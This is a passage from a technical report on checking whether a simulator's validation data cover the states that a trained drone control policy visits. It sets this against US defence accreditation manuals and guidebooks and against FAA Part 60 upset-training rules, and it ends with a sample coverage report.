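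Equal weights normally give the lowest variance when averaging independent trials, so it is not obvious why unequal weights should improve the average. The likely explanation is that the bets shrink as the running estimate approaches the simulators' prediction, so the estimate tends to stay near it. This improves the estimate when the prediction is about right but makes it worse otherwise, which would fit the failure of the skewed bank. The version that did best in the tests set its bets using the true average, which is unknown in practice. Mahboob and colleagues do not yet have a guarantee of how closely the practical version approximates that one.

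They also compared their method with their reconstruction of Badithela and colleagues' method on a simulated walking robot. With 30 pairs and 20 extra simulations, the paired method did worse than a plain average. With 3,200 extra simulations, it beat the plain average and roughly matched the betting method. The paired method still seems preferable for a safety claim, because it gives a confidence interval, while the betting method gives only an estimate.

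Both methods measure the average score of one policy under the conditions of the trials, so engineers need new trials if they retrain the policy. A few dozen trials can easily miss a rare crash. Even 60 flights without a crash are consistent with a crash rate of nearly 5%, at 95% confidence. The flights also provide validation data from the policy's own states. If 20% of the drone's real episodes enter band E, about six of 30 flights would do so, and engineers could compare the simulator's predictions with measurements there. However, even if the predictions in band E were acceptable on all six flights, they could still be unacceptable on up to 39% of such flights, at the same confidence level.

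## What do accreditation rules require, and where would a coverage measure fit?

Whoever accredits a simulator must decide whether this kind of evidence is enough. In the United States, the Department of Defense sets the rules for that decision in *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), which covers simulators that supply official test results in place of live data. The manual applies to operational testing, which checks whether a system works in realistic missions, and to live fire testing, which checks how well the system survives attacks and destroys targets. A simulator that a contractor uses only to train a policy appears to fall outside the manual, but the manual applies if testers later use the same simulator to score that policy in an official test.

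### What the simulation manual requires

The operational test agency, the military organisation that runs operational tests, accredits the simulator used for them. It starts by setting the criteria the simulator must meet, including how much uncertainty is acceptable. It cannot accredit the simulator until verification and validation are complete in the intended "domain or region of the operational envelope", roughly the range of conditions where the system has to work.

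Manual 5000.102 requires the validation plan to list the conditions that engineers will vary and describe any they will leave out that could significantly affect the results. The plan must also state how much of the envelope live data will cover and what other evidence will support the rest. So the manual already requires a coverage statement, but for the envelope rather than the states the policy visits. In the five-band drone example, the plan would state that live data cover four of the five bands, whether the policy spends 10% or 60% of its time in band E.

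The manual's paragraphs on statistics call for enough data, collected under matching conditions in live tests and simulation and spanning as much of the operational space as possible. Engineers determine how much is enough with a calculation such as a power analysis, which estimates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. Programmes also have to use experimental design techniques, such as space-filling designs, which spread test points evenly.

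Spreading the points evenly is sensible when nobody knows where the policy will go. If the drone's 200 validation samples had included 40 from each band, no policy could have a weight above 5 in any band. The effective sample size would be about 167 for the policy that spends 10% of its time in band E and 99 for the one that spends 60% there, and both would have an uncovered share of zero. But this example has only five cells. In the earlier grid of 9.8 million cells, 200 samples would leave nearly every cell empty however engineers spread them, so it matters a great deal which cells the policy visits.

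When there are no live data, the manual suggests alternatives such as sensitivity analysis, comparison with a high-fidelity model, and expert review. It also lets engineers validate a simulator's parts separately or extrapolate from physical laws, and either approach could help with band E.

This leaves open whether the agency could accredit the drone's simulator for band E. The manual says that missing live data may prevent accreditation "in some instances", but it doesn't define those instances or limit how much of the envelope can lack it. One agency might accept wind-tunnel tests and an expert review as complete validation of band E, and another might not.

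Validation reports also have to give numerical estimates of two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from random effects and shrinks with more samples, while systematic uncertainty comes from constant, unknown errors, which more samples don't reduce. Reports need both estimates even where engineers can't compare the simulator with live data, and the manual accepts rough ones. Reporting the worst-case range for the drone's average error, 0.050 to 0.150, would be one way to include band E without guessing its error.

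### Volume and density coverage

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) recommends methods without requiring them. One of them, the model validation level, includes a numerical measure of coverage. Stafford and others (2024) describe the level as a score from 0 to 9 based on how closely a simulator agrees with reference data, how authoritative those data are, and how much of the intended use they cover.

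The authority scale starts at 1 for expert judgement. Laboratory tests of components rank 3, live tests of the whole system rank 8, and data from real operations rank 9. A simulator can't score higher than its most authoritative reference data, so one compared only with component tests can score at most 3.

Agreement, which the guidebook calls fidelity, runs from 0 to 1. Engineers calculate it separately for each combination of conditions:

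fidelity = exp(−½ × [(simulated mean − real mean) / sᵣ]²) × exp(−(sₘ − sᵣ)² / (sₘ × sᵣ))

Here sᵣ and sₘ measure the spread of the real and simulated results. Each is √(s² + δ²/12), where s is the standard deviation and δ is the resolution of the data. The first factor compares the averages and the second compares the spreads.

Suppose a wing's real lift averages 100 newtons and its simulated lift averages 105, both with a spread of 5. The fidelity is then 0.61. If both spreads were 10, the same 5-newton error would give a fidelity of 0.88. A simulator can therefore score better in conditions where the real system is more variable, such as gusty air, even if its average error is no smaller.

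The guidebook defines coverage as:

scope coverage = volume coverage × density coverage

The score lies between 0 and 1. The guidebook illustrates the two factors with a diagram and refers readers to Stafford and others for the formulas. Judging by their names, volume coverage concerns how much of the intended range the data span, and density coverage concerns how densely the data fill it. A hundred flights in cruise, for example, would fill one small part of the range very densely. Because the score multiplies the two factors, good volume coverage can't make up for very poor density coverage, so the score, unlike hull volume, should fall when the data leave large holes.

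However, both factors refer to the simulator's scope, which includes the mission's conditions and their permitted values. The software calculates the score from simulated data, reference data and the scope, without a record of how often a policy visits each state. The drone's two policies would therefore get the same coverage score if they had the same intended use. Engineers could narrow the scope to the states that a policy visits, but the score would resemble the share of visited cells, not the share of occupancy.

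The overall score also combines coverage with fidelity and authority, so readers can't tell from it which of the three is low. According to the simulation guidebook, engineers can report average fidelity, average authority and coverage separately. For a trained policy, these separate figures are probably more useful than the overall score.

### Rules for AI and autonomous systems

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), issued on the same day as the simulation manual, covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature, so it doesn't apply to policies like the drone's. The simulation manual has no such exclusion and still applies to the simulator.

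For the systems it covers, Manual 5000.101 requires any simulation that supplements live data to follow the simulation manual. It also requires testers to define the operational space and collect evidence of performance across all of it. To judge whether test data are adequate, it suggests, for example, measuring how similar they are to the training data and checking whether combinations of features in the operating environment also appear in the data.

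Checking combinations this way closely resembles CODEX's set difference, but the manual's check compares the data with the operating environment rather than with the policy's log. The environment determines how much wind the drone will meet, but the drone's angle of attack depends largely on the policy.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) is about testing during development and defines coverage as "the spectrum of input conditions under which the system is understood". It lists dozens of factors that could matter, from sun angle to wildlife, and estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions or trillions of combinations of them. For simulations, it recommends sampling the range of possible states thoroughly so that testers don't miss key areas.

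Two of its other recommendations would help measure coverage of the states a policy visits. The first is to run the system's actual software in the simulator when practical, which would give testers a log of those states. The second is to use independent, government-owned simulators. A policy that has learned to exploit errors in its training simulator may score worse in another simulator with different errors, although that simulator also needs validation data from the states the policy visits.

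Neither manual requires engineers to measure how well validation data cover the states a trained policy visits, and the two guidebooks' sections on coverage and simulation don't recommend it. The manuals and these sections all describe coverage of conditions that testers plan or expect.

An agency could require such a measurement under the current rules. It sets the accreditation criteria, so it could include a maximum uncovered share. It could also reasonably interpret the "region of the operational envelope" as including every state where the policy spends a significant share of its time. If the Department of Defense wanted a general rule, its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who prescribes validation procedures under a separate department instruction, could add one to the manual.

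Both manuals appear to be current. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has a list titled *DoW Manuals & Publications* with entries up to July 2026. It shows both manuals with their original December 2024 dates and no changes. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 2026, shows no replacement for either.

The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that testers have a say in acquisition strategies, including on access to digital twins (detailed simulations of a particular system). The department agreed, and in March 2026 it was planning to revise its test policies. The recommendation doesn't mention coverage of the states a trained policy visits, but the department could add a coverage measure as part of the revision.

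### What retraining changes

Manual 5000.101 requires test plans to explain when and how often developers train their models, which tests they will repeat afterwards, and how they track versions of models and data. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), another guidebook on developmental testing, likewise recommends ongoing evaluation as developers refine a model. These rules are sensible for checking whether a new version performs well, but for a learned policy they should also include a check of whether the existing validation data still cover the states it visits.

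The autonomy guidebook gives an example of a vehicle that keeps learning after deployment and, after getting stuck on fallen branches, learns to avoid brown surfaces. The guidebook recommends that testers check whether this change was appropriate and how it affects the vehicle on other brown terrain. The change would also affect coverage. If the vehicle now drives on the grass to avoid dirt tracks, validation data from the tracks represent its driving less well, and the simulator's errors on grass matter more.

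A coverage figure therefore belongs to one version of the policy, one version of the simulator and one set of opponents. When any of these changes, engineers have to repeat part of the work:

| What changes | The policy's visits | The simulator's measured errors | Existing validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | simulate again | still valid | still usable, with new weights |
| Simulator | simulate again | recalculate | usable unless engineers fitted the simulator to them |
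| Opponent's tactics | simulate again with the new tactics | may be out of date | may no longer represent the opponent |

Retraining the policy is the easiest case. If covariate shift holds, engineers only have to count the new policy's simulated visits and recalculate the weights. They don't need new flights unless the new policy visits states the data don't cover.

A new version of the simulator can change coverage even if the policy stays the same. For example, if engineers correct the stall model so that the simulated drone recovers less easily, the drone may spend longer in band E, which increases the uncovered share.

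Improving the simulator can also use up validation data. Manual 5000.102 requires engineers to keep refining the simulator with new live data but bars them from validating it with data they used to create or fit it. If they use all ten samples from band D to correct the simulator, those samples no longer count as validation data. The uncovered share then rises from 10% to 40%, although the simulator has probably become more accurate. Engineers could avoid this increase by reserving some flights in every band for validation.

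The schedule for official tests makes frequent retraining awkward. For programmes under the director's oversight, managers must submit the final validation plan at least 30 days before the test, the accreditation or the official simulator runs. A developer who retrains the policy every week would replace it about four times in that period. A more practical plan would fix the variables, the sample threshold and the maximum uncovered share, and engineers would repeat the count with each version. The official runs should then use a version that has passed.

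### Upset training in civil flight simulators

Civil aviation has a rule that comes closer to checking visited states. Airline pilots practise recovering from upsets, such as an unintended steep bank, in simulators. These exercises can take the simulated aircraft well outside normal flight, where its aerodynamic model may be poor. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for flight simulators, known as Part 60, therefore divide the simulator's flight envelope into regions according to the evidence behind them:

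| Region | Evidence | Confidence in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-test validated | comparison with flight-test data | high |
| Wind tunnel or analytical | tunnel tests or other reliable predictions | moderate |
| Extrapolated | values extended beyond both other regions | low |

Engineers can draw these regions on a chart of angle of attack against sideslip, the angle at which air meets the aircraft from one side. To qualify a simulator for upset training, evaluators fly recoveries from nose-high, nose-low and steeply banked positions. They check that each recovery stays within the combinations of angle of attack and sideslip backed by flight tests, wind tunnel tests or analysis. Instructors also need a display that shows the simulated aircraft's position on the chart during each exercise.

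This amounts to a coverage check on the states a simulated flight visits, although it uses only two main variables and doesn't calculate a share of time. A learned policy needs a more thorough check. Pilots are taught a standard recovery, so a few manoeuvres can represent most of what they will do. A policy may find manoeuvres that no evaluator would think of flying, so engineers need logs from many simulated runs and should probably include the policy's actions among the variables.

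Dividing the envelope by type of evidence would also improve a military coverage report. If wind-tunnel tests extend through band E, the report could show that the drone's policy spends 90% of its time in states backed by flight data and 10% in states backed only by tunnel data. A 10% uncovered share alone would not distinguish this case from one where the simulator's values in band E are pure extrapolation.

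### What a coverage report would contain

The following list combines the methods described so far. None of the rules or guidebooks prescribes it. The entries use the drone example, with invented version numbers and the earlier assumption about tunnel and bench tests.

| Item | Entry for the drone |
|---|---|
| Versions | policy 7, simulator 3, air-defence crew using its original tactics |
| Variables and scaling | angle of attack in five equal bands; speed, payload, gusts and control movements left out |
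| Source of visits | 2,000 simulated runs, with one step drawn at random from each |
| Threshold | at least one validation sample per band, fixed before anyone looked at the log |
| Uncovered share | 10%, with a 95% interval of 8.7% to 11.3%; 40% if each band needs 20 samples |
| Weighted error where data exist | 0.056 on average in bands A to D, which adds 0.050 to the policy's overall average |
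| Effective sample size | 63, or about 17 after allowing for similar errors within each of the 20 flights |
| Claim for uncovered states | error in band E is at most 0.15, based on wind-tunnel and bench tests |
| Overall average error | between 0.050 and 0.065 with that claim, or 0.050 and 0.150 without it, before sampling error |

The interval for the uncovered share reflects only the uncertainty from running a limited number of simulations, so engineers should check the share against flight logs once the policy has flown.

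The list of omitted variables may be the most important entry. An aerodynamicist who sees that payload is missing can object that the wing bends under heavy loads, a problem no one could find from the report's percentages. If the report gives the overall error both with and without the claim about band E, the agency can decide how far to trust the tunnel tests. If it doubts them, it can use 0.150 as the upper limit and either restrict the accreditation to bands A to D or ask for flights in band E.
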